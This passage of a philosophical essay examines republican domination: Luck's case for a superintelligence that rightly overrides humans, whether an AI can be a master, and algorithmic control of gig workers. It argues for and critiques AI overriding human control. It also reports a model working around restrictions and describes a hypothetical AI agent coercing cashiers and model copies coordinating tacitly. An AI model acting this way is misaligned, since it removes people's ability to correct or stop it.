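Luck himself rejects the first premise and supports this with two imagined futures. In both, people build a friendly superintelligence and use it to develop technologies that transform them. Despite the AI's efforts, the technologies make people decadent. They come to fear losing their luxuries and decide to attack any alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to building one. In one future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can act against human interests when appropriate, and it stops the attack.

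Luck thinks the future in which the AI stops the attack is better, even though the AI dominates people. He concludes that people should want an AI that never acts against their interests for the wrong reasons, rather than one that never acts against their interests at all. They should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much as they can have while something can still override them when that is right.

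Most people would probably agree about which future is better, but the example doesn't clearly set freedom against another value. Without the AI's intervention, humanity would dominate every civilisation it didn't destroy, so a republican who cares about the aliens' freedom could prefer the intervention for the sake of freedom. Stopping the attack also doesn't take a basic liberty from anyone, because a basic liberty must be one that everyone could exercise at once, and the liberty to conquer one's neighbours isn't.

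In that future, people lose control over everything else the AI could do to them. An AI that could disable warships but had no power over anyone's savings or speech would stop the attack with much less domination. A court with its own fleet would also stop it with much less domination, if humans and aliens controlled the court together. A superintelligence able to defeat a whole civilisation's fleet might be hard to confine to disabling warships, which is a reason to prefer the court.

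### Who decides when interference is right

Luck also thinks it would be wrong to override a parent who scolds a child slightly too harshly, but right to stop one who burns a child with a cigarette. Some cases in between are unclear, but he expects a superintelligence to be much better than people at telling where the line is.

That would not help people who cannot tell whether the AI forbids the right things. Suppose it forbids parents to send seven-year-olds to boarding school. It may understand children better than any parent, or its training may have given it a mistaken idea of what children need. Either way, it would be confident and nobody could overrule it. If parents could appeal to a body that the AI had to obey, they could still follow the AI's judgement most of the time, but it would no longer dominate them. So Luck's proposal matters only where people have no such appeal, where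 they are also least able to correct the AI's mistakes.

Whether anyone can be "rightly dominated", as Luck puts it, depends on the definition of domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as an unjust or morally illegitimate form of social power, which makes the phrase a contradiction. Pettit's definition requires only that the power be unchecked, so under it people might have good reason to accept some domination.

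Luck says he is not particularly confident that an AI would be the right kind of agent, and he allows that developing a friendly superintelligence could turn out very badly. In his argument, God is good by definition, but someone would have to show that an AI was good. In *There is no "AI" in "Freedom" or in "God"*, Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024) call his approach "highly problematic" if people understand how the AI works, and even more so if they don't.

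Luck finds some support in Pettit, who wrote in 1997 that perhaps only "god-like" or "machine-like" creatures could sustain the republic he had described. Luck admits that the remark may be rhetorical. Even taken literally, it is about how hard it is to find officials who would follow the rules. A republic might well want an incorruptible machine as an official, provided its citizens could dismiss the machine.

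### Parents and children

Luck's everyday example of justified domination is parenting, where he relies on Gheaus's *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination* (2020). Young children can't control the rules they live under, or even fully understand them, so Gheaus uses Pettit's older test of whether power tracks people's interests. By that standard, parents have a great deal of arbitrary power. They decide where a child lives and whom she sees, and in many places they can refuse to have her vaccinated.

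Gheaus argues that removing all of this power would harm children. Parents make countless decisions, often with no time to think, and some will put the parent's convenience ahead of the child's good. Officials could prevent that only by watching families constantly, which would destroy the intimacy children need. So it is in children's interests to be raised by people who could sometimes act against those interests with impunity.

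Gheaus's conclusion supports Luck less than he might hope, because she regards the domination that remains as regrettable and wants to minimize it. She would allow parents to keep other adults out of a child's life only for the child's own sake. She suggests compulsory early day care and a secular form of god-parenting, so that children whose parents failed them could turn to another adult they knew well. Her main objection is to monopolies of care, and a single superintelligence that nobody could escape would be a monopoly on a much larger scale.

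Gheaus's reason for tolerating some parental domination doesn't carry over to AI either. She says children need attentive and affectionate human beings "rather than robots". Inspecting an AI's decisions about electricity or hospital beds would not spoil a relationship that anyone needs. People might want privacy with an AI companion, but the same AI would not have to run the electricity grid.

Children also grow up, and Gheaus notes in *Republican Families?* that less paternalism is justified as a child becomes able to judge for herself. A superintelligence's power would not shrink as people became wiser, and the gap between it and them could widen. Some adults permanently need others to make decisions for them, but that power is justified because they cannot give or withhold consent. Luck mentions the argument that humanity as a whole is too immature to govern itself, but declines to make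 it. Without that argument, parenting shows that domination is sometimes permissible, but not that it is permissible to dominate competent adults permanently.

### Kolodny's objection to inferiority

Kolodny has a different explanation of what is bad about having a master. In *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?*, he distinguishes three kinds of claim that people have on one another. They can claim help in leading a fulfilling life, object to invasions of their bodies and perhaps their property, and object to being set beneath another natural person in a social hierarchy. On Rorotoko, a site where authors discuss their books, Kolodny calls the absence of such a hierarchy a kind of liberty, that of "having no other individual as master".

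A person can be inferior to someone who has more power, gives orders that people generally obey, or receives more respect and courtesy without having earned it. Some of these inequalities are harmless. As Wilson (2024) explains in a review of Kolodny's *The Pecking Order*, an inequality matters less if it is brief, easy to escape or limited in content, or if the two people are equals in some other relationship. It also matters less if the power belongs to an office. A tax inspector who serves only public purposes, and uses no more discretion than the job requires, does not personally rank above the taxpayer.

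Only individual human beings can be one another's equals or inferiors. Kolodny calls it a category mistake to think of someone as the equal or inferior of Indonesia, the Roman Catholic Church or Procter and Gamble.

His argument is about people and human institutions, so applying it to AI requires inference. An AI is not a natural person, so on his view it presumably could not subordinate anyone. People could complain if it harmed them, but not about ranking beneath it, and a restrained AI would not harm them.

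However, the AI's owners are natural persons. Kolodny notes that when a family collectively owns a slave, the slave may be inferior to each member of the family. By the same reasoning, if five directors of a company can tell the city's AI whose electricity to cut, the residents may be inferior to each director.

Oddly, this inference implies that if a warehouse replaced its manager with an AI that nobody controls and that gives the same orders, the workers would lose their complaint about ranking beneath the manager. Yet their working day would be the same, and they would no longer have a person to argue with. Kolodny can still object to the replacement. According to Pettit, he accepts that subjection to an "alien power" may be objectionable in itself, but he thinks inferiority to another person is more clearly so.

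Whether the five directors subordinate the residents also depends on how everyone behaves. In Kolodny's theory, as Pettit sets it out, greater power amounts to subordination only if the stronger party exercises or endorses it, or the weaker party submits to it. Endorsing power includes welcoming it or accepting gifts meant to placate its holder. Submitting includes fearing the power or feeling grateful when it isn't used. So the directors would subordinate nobody if they never used their power and sincerely regretted having it, and the residents neither feared them nor felt indebted to them.

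### Torvald and Nora

Pettit objects that this makes subordination too easy to end. He uses the example of Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If her problem is subordination, Pettit argues, it is solved once Torvald feels only goodwill towards her and perhaps even regrets his power. But if her problem is domination, his goodwill is not enough and the law has to change. A good law would protect her whether or not either of them noticed it, much as antibodies protect people who don't know they have them.

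Kolodny's view also has an awkward implication. If the weaker party can end her subordination by refusing to submit, Pettit argues, she is partly to blame when it continues. In the city, residents who felt grateful to the directors for keeping the lights on would help make themselves inferior.

Pettit overstates how much one person's goodwill can achieve. By his own summary, any one of the three conditions is enough for subordination, so Torvald cannot end it alone while Nora still fears him. He also cannot change how everyone else treats her. If bankers and shopkeepers defer to husbands and ignore wives, Nora has a lower standing than Torvald, which Kolodny also counts as inferiority. Even if Nora stopped fearing him and other people treated her as his equal, Torvald could still change his mind, and the law would still favor him.

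Wilson suggests how a believer in social equality could take this into account. Wilson argues that equal relationships matter partly because they assure people that others won't try to subordinate them. People are vulnerable and their lives extend over time, so they need confidence about the future as well as decent treatment now. Nora would want assurance about how she would be treated next year, and residents would want the same from the owners of an AI.

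Slavery cannot show whether Pettit or Kolodny has the better explanation, because a slave is in the master's power and also ranks beneath him. Pettit quotes the philosopher Jake Zuehl's remark that the wrongness of such cases is "heavily overdetermined". If nobody controlled the AI, the residents would be in its power without ranking beneath any person, so inferiority could not explain any complaint they still had.

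Many people would say that people dominated by a benevolent AI do have a complaint, which favours Pettit. But some of that reaction may come from fear of what the AI might do, which Carter and Kramer can explain by the probability of interference. If people imagine an AI that is certain to leave them alone, the complaint seems weaker.

### What people could accept in exchange

Someone who thinks domination is bad can still accept some of it in return for medicine, safety or wealth if non-domination is one good among several, but not if it is a constraint that no benefit can override. Gheaus, who draws this distinction, finds it hard to endorse a constraint that would require children to give up intimacy with their parents. Such a constraint would also require people to refuse a cure for a plague that was about to kill everyone if an AI would supply it only on condition that it ruled them,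 and few would refuse.

Anyone who weighs freedom against other goods needs to know how much of the benefit depends on the domination. Suppose that 10,000 people in a country die each year from treatable illnesses. If an AI ran the hospitals and doctors could overrule it, the number would fall to 5,000. If nobody could overrule it, the number would fall to 4,000, because doctors are sometimes wrong to intervene. The AI without an override would save 6,000 lives a year, but only 1,000 of those depend on doctors being unable to overrule it.

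Some people would give up control of hospital treatment to save 1,000 lives a year. They should also allow for the disasters an override could prevent. Let $p$ be the yearly chance of a mistake that would kill 50,000 people and that doctors would have stopped if they could. Removing the override saves lives on average only if

$$1{,}000 > 50{,}000\,p, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p < 0.02$$

Above 2 per cent, the exchange leads to more deaths as well as less freedom. Below that, it saves lives, but people who agree on all the numbers may still disagree about how many lives saved would justify the loss of control.

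Medical knowledge is among the easier benefits to accept, because people can keep it. Once an AI has designed a vaccine, human factories can go on making it even if the AI stops helping. A cure can also increase people's freedom, since Pettit thinks they may need resources as well as protection to exercise their basic liberties. A monthly income from the AI would be riskier, because the AI could stop paying it, and people who had given up their jobs would depend on the AI more each year. Land, machines or shares that the AI could not take back would be safer.

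Safety is harder to separate from power. A system that guards against engineered viruses or hostile AIs might have to act within minutes, and an attacker could take over any override that people kept. If the danger were great enough, someone might reasonably accept an unchecked power for this purpose, but would still want it to cover as little as possible, so that a system able to shut down a laboratory could not also close a newspaper.

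Who agrees to the exchange also matters. Gheaus thinks domination is less objectionable between adults who accept it for love, because they can choose whether to put up with it and can leave, though they would lose something by leaving. A country that voted to put itself permanently under a superintelligence would also bind the people who voted against it and everyone born afterwards. Like young children, those born later would be unable to leave, but they would never outgrow the AI's authority.

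## Whether an AI can dominate, or only the people behind it

A country that puts itself under a superintelligence acquires a new master only if an AI can be a master. Domination is subjection to another agent's will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a complaint against other people, so weather and disease, which have no will, can ruin lives but dominate people only metaphorically. If an AI too can dominate only metaphorically, republicans have to look for the master among the people who own it or give it orders.

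Whether an AI itself can dominate matters most when there is nobody behind it. Suppose the company that owned the city AI has dissolved, and nobody can direct or stop the system. The residents have a master if the AI is an agent, but otherwise their position is closer to that of villagers living below a dam. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) treats the superintelligence itself as the master, but in much of the writing on algorithms already in use, the blame falls on the people behind them.

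### What makes something an agent

According to Pettit, a system is an agent if it can achieve a goal reliably across a range of changes in its surroundings, guided by its representations of those surroundings. It doesn't have to succeed every time. Feelings and consciousness are not part of the definition, and Pettit applies it to companies and councils as well as to people.

A thermostat comes close to being an agent by this definition alone, because it uses its temperature reading to keep a room at 20 degrees in summer and winter. But Pettit also requires a dominating agent to be aware of its power to interfere. A thermostat registers nothing about the people in the room, so it could not turn off the heating to make them leave.

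Pettit's reason for this requirement is that someone who doesn't know he has the means to interfere cannot decide to use them. This suggests that an AI would not need to be conscious to meet the requirement, because it could decide to use its power if it represented that power and took it into account in its plans. A stricter reader might insist on consciousness, but that would seem to rule out companies too. One could reply that a company is aware through its members, while an AI has no members.

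Pettit distinguishes agents that make plans from agents that only take them. A plan-making agent works out what each situation requires, so it can pursue its goal in an open-ended range of them. A plan-taking agent has ready-made plans for a limited number of situations and only has to recognise which one it is in. A local council makes plans when it decides how to reduce dangers on the roads, in schools and on beaches. The life-savers it hires take plans for particular situations, such as when a current carries a swimmer out to sea or a swimmer gets cramp in deep water.

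Both plan-making and plan-taking agents can dominate. The council, which makes plans, would dominate the residents of one district if it had the power to discriminate against them. The life-savers, who take plans, would dominate beachgoers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim, though such a power fits the definition of plan-taking awkwardly because it goes beyond following ready-made plans. The distinction is still useful for judging software, because anyone who can read a plan-taking agent's plans can find out how it might interfere with people, whereas a plan-making agent has no set list of plans to read.

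### A program, an agent and ten copies

Pettit's paper is about people and institutions, so applying his conditions to software takes some inference. For example, a supermarket's scheduling program might follow fixed rules and cancel the most recently hired cashier's shift when it forecasts fewer than 200 customers an hour. The program is at most a plan-taking agent. It registers customer forecasts and hiring dates, but it has no representation of its power over the cashier and could not cut her hours for joining a union unless someone wrote that rule. The program therefore dominates nobody, but a manager who can rewrite its rules at will dominates the cashier.

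Now suppose the manager replaces the program with an AI agent, tells it to keep wages below 40,000 dollars a month, and gives it access to the rota and staff messages. The agent drafts a rota and asks two cashiers to swap shifts. When they refuse, it warns them that people who turn down swaps will get fewer hours next month. Nobody wrote a rule telling it to do this. If it warned them because it worked out that they needed the hours, it represented its power over them and used that power in a plan.

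Current models can find methods their developers did not intend, as Claude did when it worked around restrictions in the cases Anthropic reported in October. The agent could have a will of its own even though its goal came from the manager. A foreman also gets his goals from his employer, and he can dominate the workers whose hours he chooses to cut. A current AI agent therefore plausibly meets Pettit's conditions, though only for the choices its job covers and only while someone keeps it running.

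Many copies of one model could have power that no single copy has. Suppose a town's ten supermarkets are the only places where a cashier can find work, and each has a 30 per cent chance of rejecting her. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject her is

$$0.3^{10} \approx 0.000006$$

or about six in a million. If all ten use copies of a model that judges her in exactly the same way, the chance is 30 per cent.

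The copies' identical verdicts aren't enough to make them a group that dominates her. In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Frank Lovett and Pettit describe three ways people can do together what none could do alone. Consumers who move prices through their separate purchases are a mere multitude. Consumers who organise a boycott are a team, because they coordinate for a limited purpose. A company is a group agent, because it has procedures for forming common judgements and pursuing common purposes in many situations.

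If each copy rejects the cashier for a gap in her work history, without regard to what the others do, the copies are a multitude. She cannot find work, but no agent has decided to keep her out of work.

The copies could become a team by meeting the condition in Pettit's café, where racist customers dominate a newcomer if each customer knows the others would back him. Suppose each copy is ready to reject anyone who has complained about automated hiring, and expects the others to do the same. A cashier who wants a job anywhere in town then has to keep quiet. Like the three copies that might run the city together, these copies may not need to exchange messages. But each would have to recognise that the other supermarkets use the same model, and that their different instructions would not change its behaviour. That is far from certain, since Kutasov and colleagues found that just giving Claude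 Sonnet 4 another name in a test changed how often it misbehaved.

If a central system collected the copies' judgements and assigned each one a task, the copies would form a group agent, or a single plan-making agent running on ten computers.

Copies that don't yet expect one another's support would not dominate the cashier, but that would give her little protection. People in a café may realise their combined strength at different times or not at all. Copies in similar situations are likely to reason alike, so they could become a team almost at once.

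### The people who own and direct the system

Muldoon and Raekstad (2022), in *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy*, argue that bosses dominate workers through software. They define algorithmic domination as being subject to a dominating power whose operations an algorithm directly determines, at least in part. "Directly" means that the algorithm can instruct people without a human first having to interpret the instructions or make a decision. The owners and managers share beliefs and intentions about how to manage the workers, so they act as a group agent. Muldoon and Raekstad hold that this remains true even if the system needs almost no human involvement, because the bosses chose to introduce it and continue to sustain it.

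They also mention an imaginary legislator who sets up a dominating regime run by automata and dies soon afterwards. They call this algorithmic domination too, but take no position on whether impersonal systems can dominate in general. The case shows a limit of their argument about bosses. The legislator is to blame for the regime, but once dead he is nobody's master, because he can no longer change or stop it. Similarly, bosses are responsible for a system because they chose it, but they remain masters through it only while they can still direct or withdraw it. The supermarket manager can do that, but nobody in the city can.

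Systems that learn raise another difficulty. Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, explains that learning weakens the link between what designers do and how a system behaves, so there may be no individual to reasonably hold responsible for a decision. Maas answers that the developers and the organisations using the system, taken together, still have power over the people it affects. But they could be a group that acts together or just many unconnected people. A supermarket manager has power over the cashiers even if he cannot predict whose hours the AI will cut, because he can stop it, while a volunteer whose free code ends up in the supermarket's software has no such power.

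If the owners are the masters, the restraints should apply to them. Banning one program would achieve little, because the owners could replace it with another, and a promise to use it kindly would leave their power intact. Muldoon and Raekstad suggest that workers who own and run the business could use similar software without being dominated.

### The structures around the system

Gädeke counts a power as domination only if social norms and practices sustain it. Besides the person who holds the power, Gädeke considers the "peripheral agents" who uphold those norms. In a traditional marriage, these agents don't dominate the wife themselves, but the husband's power depends on them. Similarly, a supermarket's power over a cashier depends on courts that enforce its contracts and on staff who carry out the AI's decisions.

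Gädeke calls it interpersonal domination when a particular person has such power over someone. She calls it systemic domination when a woman in a sexist society avoids every man who could have power over her but still lives under norms that deny her equal standing. A cashier who has never applied to any of the ten supermarkets might be in a comparable position if the whole town treated the model's assessment as the measure of a good worker.

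Lovett and Pettit accept that structures dominate, but only in a derived sense, by making it possible for agents to dominate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stronger view, William Clare Roberts's reading of Marx, on which market forces themselves dominate people because producers have to make whatever is most profitable or go out of business. If that is domination, ten uncoordinated copies of an AI that keep a cashier out of work might also be part of a system that dominates her.

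Pettit can agree that she has a complaint without agreeing that she is dominated. He argues that an injustice always gives someone grounds for complaint but may have no offender. When a new technology makes people's skills redundant, for instance, they can complain to the state because it could fix the problem, even if it did not cause it.

Maas uses a similar distinction to explain why people disagree about remedies for digital domination. On an interactional view, the problem is that someone can use a system to interfere arbitrarily with people's choices, so the remedies are to make systems more transparent, involve the public in designing them and regulate them better. On one structural view, AI mainly worsens older injustices such as racism, so the remedy is to end those injustices. Maas finds this too narrow, because ChatGPT also disrupted the work of teachers and scriptwriters who did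 not belong to marginalised groups.

Maas prefers to blame an economic order that lets innovators release new technology before there are rules for it. On this view, "potential successful innovators" dominate everyone in a digital society, and the remedy is to bring innovation under public control. Pettit could object that innovators who have not yet appeared might dominate people one day but do not do so now. Maas can reply that people meanwhile suffer systemic domination, which on Gädeke's account requires no particular dominator. But that reply makes it misleading to say that future innovators dominate them.

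Gädeke's structural account also has trouble with a superintelligence that could do without courts, banks and engineers, though it can cover an AI that relies on them. She regards status and domination as social practices between humans, so she explicitly sets aside the case of a deity or alien so powerful that it needs no support from peripheral agents.

### An artificial will

According to Pettit, the "will universality" that Kolodny attributes to republicans extends to the will of a "collective or artificial person". Kolodny probably means states and companies, since political philosophers have long called these artificial persons. Sparrow applies the idea to AI. If a company can dominate people because it forms judgements and acts on them, an AI that does the same should be able to dominate people too.

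Kolodny says that the state, without its "robes and badges", is other people. A company is also made up of people, but an AI is not, which affects how people can restrain it. A government can fine or imprison a company's directors, who can make the company behave differently. If an AI has a will that nobody directs, people have to limit what it can do or keep a way to stop it.

Maas is reluctant to separate AI from the people around it, and calls talk of technology dominating people shorthand. But Maas also accepts that an algorithmic system can be an agent, because its state changes depending on whom it interacts with. That test is too weak, since a vending machine also responds differently to different customers. Pettit's conditions are better because they exclude vending machines without requiring the system to include a human.

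### Two masters

Nothing in republican theory limits a person to one master. A slave could be at the mercy of both the owner of a plantation and the overseer who ran it. Whether people have two masters when a company uses an AI depends on what the company and the AI could each do without the other's permission:

| Arrangement | Is the owner a master? | Is the AI a master? | Whom to restrain |
|---|---|---|---|
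| A fixed program that the owner can rewrite | Yes | No | The owner |
| An AI agent that chooses its own methods but that the owner can stop | Yes | Yes, within its job and until the owner steps in | Both |
| A powerful AI that obeys its owner but could refuse | Yes, while the AI obeys | Yes, and the owner is also in its power | Both, but the owner cannot restrain the AI |
| A powerful AI that nobody can direct or stop | No, though the owner may be to blame for it | Yes | The AI |

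These answers assume that the people affected have no control of their own and the AI agents meet Pettit's conditions. Someone who thinks no AI can have a will would answer "no" throughout the third column, and would have to say that people in the last arrangement have no master.

Restraining either the supermarket manager or the AI agent can increase the other's power over the cashiers. If the manager has to approve every step the agent takes, all the power over the cashiers stays with the manager. If the developer instead trains the agent to refuse orders to punish union members, the agent may protect the cashiers from the manager, but only for as long as it keeps refusing. The cashiers would depend less on both if they could themselves appeal to a body able to overrule the manager and stop the agent.

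## Algorithms that manage gig workers

About 43 million people in the European Union work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). Companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use software to hire these workers, assign them jobs, set their pay and dismiss them. The companies typically treat them as freelancers, who in theory have no boss. Muldoon and Raekstad argue that the companies still dominate the workers.

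Muldoon and Raekstad define algorithmic domination as domination, in Pettit's 2012 sense, by a power whose operation an algorithm directly determines, at least in part.

"Directly" means that no human has to interpret the instructions before they reach the worker. An app that sends a courier an order, a route and a fee determines the courier's work directly, even if engineers watch the system and step in when something goes wrong. If a dispatcher reads a forecast and then phones the courier, the forecast doesn't determine anything directly, because the dispatcher could ignore it.

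Either half of the definition can hold without the other. A navigation app gives a driver instructions but has no power over her if she can ignore them without consequences. A foreman who can fire workers at will has power over them without using any software.

### Three managerial powers

Managers can control what workers know, decide who does which task and how, and assess workers to reward or punish them. Muldoon and Raekstad argue that software strengthens all three powers.

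Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark (2016) describe an example of controlled information in an early study of Uber. The app told a driver the passenger's average rating but not the destination, so she couldn't tell whether a trip would be too short to be worth taking or would leave her somewhere inconvenient. Rosenblat and Stark concluded that Uber's control over drivers rests on such inequalities of information and power. Workers who send the company a question often get a template reply, and may not know whether a person or a program made the decision they are asking about. Withholding the destination isn't lying, so it isn't clearly interference on Pettit's list. But it makes the company's other powers harder to resist, because a driver can't challenge what is hidden from her.

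The app also selects which courier to offer a job to and sets the pay. Many companies use dynamic pricing, in which software changes the fee from job to job. They can use it to bring workers online at busy times and can tailor it to a particular worker's behavior. Griesbach and colleagues (2019) studied food couriers in New York City and found that these apps' markets can be understood only as part of a technical system that constrains workers' choices.

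Much of the assessment of workers comes from customer ratings, which the software uses to reward or penalise them. Good ratings may bring guaranteed hourly pay, while bad ones may lead to "deactivation", the suspension or closure of a worker's account. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully penalised riders. Simet and Bacciarelli explain that the system reduced riders' access to shifts if they had missed work, even because of illness or a strike. A penalty for striking affects freedom of association, which Pettit counts among the basic liberties.

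### Declining a job

Drivers can usually decline a job, so it is less obvious that anyone is interfering with them. Muldoon and Raekstad respond with Pettit's point that penalising an option interferes with a person's choice. Suppose a driver can accept a trip, log off, or decline it and wait for the next one. If the company gives her worse jobs after a refusal, it has replaced the third option with a penalised version. This interferes with her choice even if the penalty is too small to change her mind.

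The penalty for refusing a trip will often be large enough to make a driver accept one she would rather decline. Suppose the trip pays 6 pounds and she expects the next one to pay 8. She would rather wait, but if refusing costs her 3 pounds in lost work later, waiting is worth only 5, so she accepts. Anyone reading the company's records would see only that she took the job. The penalty can also be more serious than lost money. Simet and Bacciarelli report that, in Human Rights Watch research across a dozen countries, drivers said they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk.

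A company could reply that it rewards drivers for accepting trips and doesn't punish them for declining. On Pettit's view, a reward that people can refuse leaves their original options in place. But the company also sets the ordinary rate, which determines whether a payment counts as a reward. If it cut fares by a tenth and then offered the old rate to drivers who accepted nearly every trip, it would in effect be penalising refusals. Deactivation is more clearly a penalty, since it takes away work the driver would otherwise have had.

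Muldoon and Raekstad also count dynamic pricing as interference, because it lets companies change what each option is worth. But a lower offer isn't interference in itself. A customer who offers a plumber less than last time doesn't interfere with the plumber's choices. The claim is more convincing when the fee depends on the worker's past refusals, because a low offer is then a penalty. A company that can impose such penalties at will has power over its workers even before it imposes any.

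### Evidence on pay and deactivation

Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) examines seven companies in the United States, six of which set pay with algorithms that workers cannot inspect. Its researchers interviewed 95 workers in 13 states between 2021 and 2023 and surveyed 127 in Texas. After subtracting expenses and the cost of benefits that employees would receive, the median worker in the survey earned $5.12 an hour, nearly 30 per cent below the federal minimum wage.

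Forty of the 127 workers said a platform had deactivated their account at least once. Platforms later cleared nearly half of the 40 of wrongdoing. Most of the 40 said they received no explanation or an inadequate one. They generally had to appeal through the app, or by email to call-centre staff with little authority to reverse the decision.

Human Rights Watch takes the cleared cases as a sign of a high error rate. The survey can't establish that rate, because its sample wasn't random and it counted workers rather than decisions. The survey is better evidence about the eyeball test, which asks whether people have good reason for fear. Sixty-five of the workers said they were fearful or very fearful of deactivation. That fear is reasonable if platforms suspend workers who are later cleared, because behaving well is then not enough to protect them.

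The best evidence on pay comes from the United Kingdom. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers between 2016 and 2024. The drivers had obtained their records from Uber under data protection law, so the figures did not rely on memory.

Uber used to calculate fares from time and distance and keep a fixed share, at first 20 and later 25 per cent. In early 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London, under which the passenger's price and the driver's fee vary separately. Binns and colleagues found that Uber's median share rose over the following year, and that its share reached 50 per cent on some trips. Drivers spent more time waiting without pay, and their earnings became harder to predict. Most earned less per hour, though a few earned more.

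The drivers were volunteers, and a comparison of the years before and after the change can't rule out other causes, such as more drivers competing for the same passengers. An Uber spokesman had earlier said that its share had been stable for many years. Drivers can't check this for individual trips because the app doesn't show them what the passenger paid and Uber forbids them to ask. Since December 2024, Uber has told them its average share each week.

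Uber could replace its whole method of paying drivers and keep the new calculation secret. To a republican, that power matters more than low pay, which is not itself domination.

Regulators can check this kind of power, but slowly. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824.99 million euros over events between 2018 and 2022, after complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber's software had suspended accounts when it detected possible fraud or low ratings, and had permanently closed some whose ratings stayed low (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). Uber has stopped the violations and is appealing against the fine. It says its policies now include human review and let drivers contest suspensions (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*). The fine came four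 years after the last of the events, a long delay for drivers who depend on each week's fares.

### Choosing hours and leaving

Unlike most employees, gig workers can log on when they like, use several apps and stop working for a company without notice. Muldoon and Raekstad accept that workers value this flexibility.

Van Doorn (2024), in *The contingencies of platform power and risk management in the gig economy*, discusses a model by the sociologists Steven Vallas and Juliet Schor in which a platform is a "permissive potentate". The platform lets workers control their schedules and methods and lets customers do much of the evaluation, but it keeps control of prices, data and who gets which job. A driver can therefore choose to work on Friday evening but has no say in the pay.

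A better objection is that workers can leave. If a driver could replace her income tomorrow, a company would have little to threaten her with. Pettit and the political theorist Robert Taylor think workers can have considerable control over their work under the right conditions, such as open and competitive markets or a basic income. Muldoon and Raekstad side with republicans who disagree because a worker who can leave any particular company still has to work for some company. But that alone doesn't show that any one company dominates her, since a company that everyone could easily leave would have to treat its workers well to keep them.

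The answer depends on how easily workers can leave in practice. In the Texas survey, 44 of the 127 workers could not have covered an emergency expense of 400 dollars and another 64 would have had to borrow, so few could afford a month without work. A second app also helps less when one company dominates the market, and Human Rights Watch puts Uber's share of American ride-hailing at 76 per cent and DoorDash's share of food delivery at 67 per cent. But only 31 per cent of current or recent platform workers told the Pew Research Center in 2021 that platform work was their main source of income. A student who delivers meals for spending money is much less exposed to the same software than a parent who relies on the work to pay the rent.

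### Whether the software adds anything

Because of differences like these, van Doorn thinks research on algorithmic management misses much of what matters. In a five-year project on food delivery and domestic cleaning in Amsterdam, Berlin and New York, van Doorn studied how gig work fits into people's wider lives. According to van Doorn, nearly all gig workers find that platforms reduce some risks and create others. A migrant whom no ordinary employer will hire may be able to pay her rent by working through an app, but then depend on it to keep her home.

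Van Doorn adds that the support that protects workers from a platform can make them dependent on someone else. A courier whose husband has a good salary can refuse bad jobs, but she may then need to keep her husband happy. Republicans should welcome this point, because escaping one power can require submitting to another. It also adds housing, welfare and migration policy to the possible remedies. It doesn't show that the platform's power is harmless, and van Doorn agrees that the more a worker's livelihood depends on a platform, the less power she is likely to have.

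A more sceptical critic might attribute the domination entirely to poverty and weak employment law, since day labourers feared foremen long before there were apps. Muldoon and Raekstad concede that this form of power is not radically new and that it relies on employment law and property relations, but they think software adds to it in two ways. Software can adjust every job for every worker, while a human manager can watch and correct only so many people. Workers can also sometimes win concessions from a human supervisor, but an app gives them nobody to bargain with.

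In Britain, Uber drivers gained better legal status, but the company kept much of its power over their pay. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that Uber had wrongly classified its drivers as independent contractors, and that their working time included time spent logged in and available for trips. Uber made some changes, but according to Binns and colleagues it still pays drivers only from the time they set out for a pickup. Two years after the ruling, it introduced dynamic pricing.

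This doesn't isolate the effect of the software, since Uber could have cut a fixed rate by letter. But it could hardly have set a separate price for every trip that way. The sceptic is probably right about where most of the power comes from, but Muldoon and Raekstad are right that software lets a company use that power over far more of a worker's choices.

### Worker-owned platforms

If the companies' power is the problem, the same technology might be harmless under someone else's control. Muldoon and Raekstad describe how two cooperatives operated in 2022: CoopCycle, a European federation of delivery cooperatives, and Eva, a member-owned ride-hailing service. CoopCycle's own software takes orders, uses couriers' locations to match them with deliveries, and calculates routes and times.

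In a cooperative that its workers own and manage, a courier may still get instructions from an algorithm with no human in between. The power to interfere remains, but the people subject to it share control of it. They can decide together how long a delivery should take and what the software should aim for when it assigns jobs. They can also use the data it collects to plan their work, and handle discipline through a known procedure with a right of appeal.

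Muldoon and Raekstad expect such a cooperative to do without dynamic pricing and most of the rewards and punishments that Uber's program uses, because members who share the profits already have a reason to do good work. So they show that automated dispatch is compatible with freedom, but not that every managerial algorithm is. Members could still vote for dynamic pricing. Whether it would then dominate a courier who voted against it depends on how equally members share control and whether she can contest its effects on her.

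A rival that pays less and advertises more may also drive a cooperative out of business or force it to copy the rival's methods, as the socialist Rosa Luxemburg warned. Managers can gain power if most members stop taking part in decisions. Workers may even find it harder to complain than in a private firm, because everyone is supposed to be on the same side. Muldoon and Raekstad therefore recommend cooperatives with some caution.

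### The Platform Work Directive

Most gig workers don't own their platform, and the European Union has tried to give them rights against the companies that do. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, required member states to put a set of protections into national law by 2 December 2026. Its rules on algorithms cover genuinely self-employed workers as well as employees, and bear on all three managerial powers:

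| Power | What a platform has to do | What it can still decide within the law |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling information | Tell workers which automated systems it uses, the main factors those systems consider and how much each factor matters. Tell them before it makes changes that affect working conditions. | Which factors to use, except for banned data such as private conversations or predictions of union activity |
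| Assigning tasks and setting pay | Explain individual automated decisions. Evaluate their effects at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. | Who gets each job and what it pays |
| Assessing, rewarding and punishing | Have a human being make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account. Give written reasons. | What conduct leads to a suspension |

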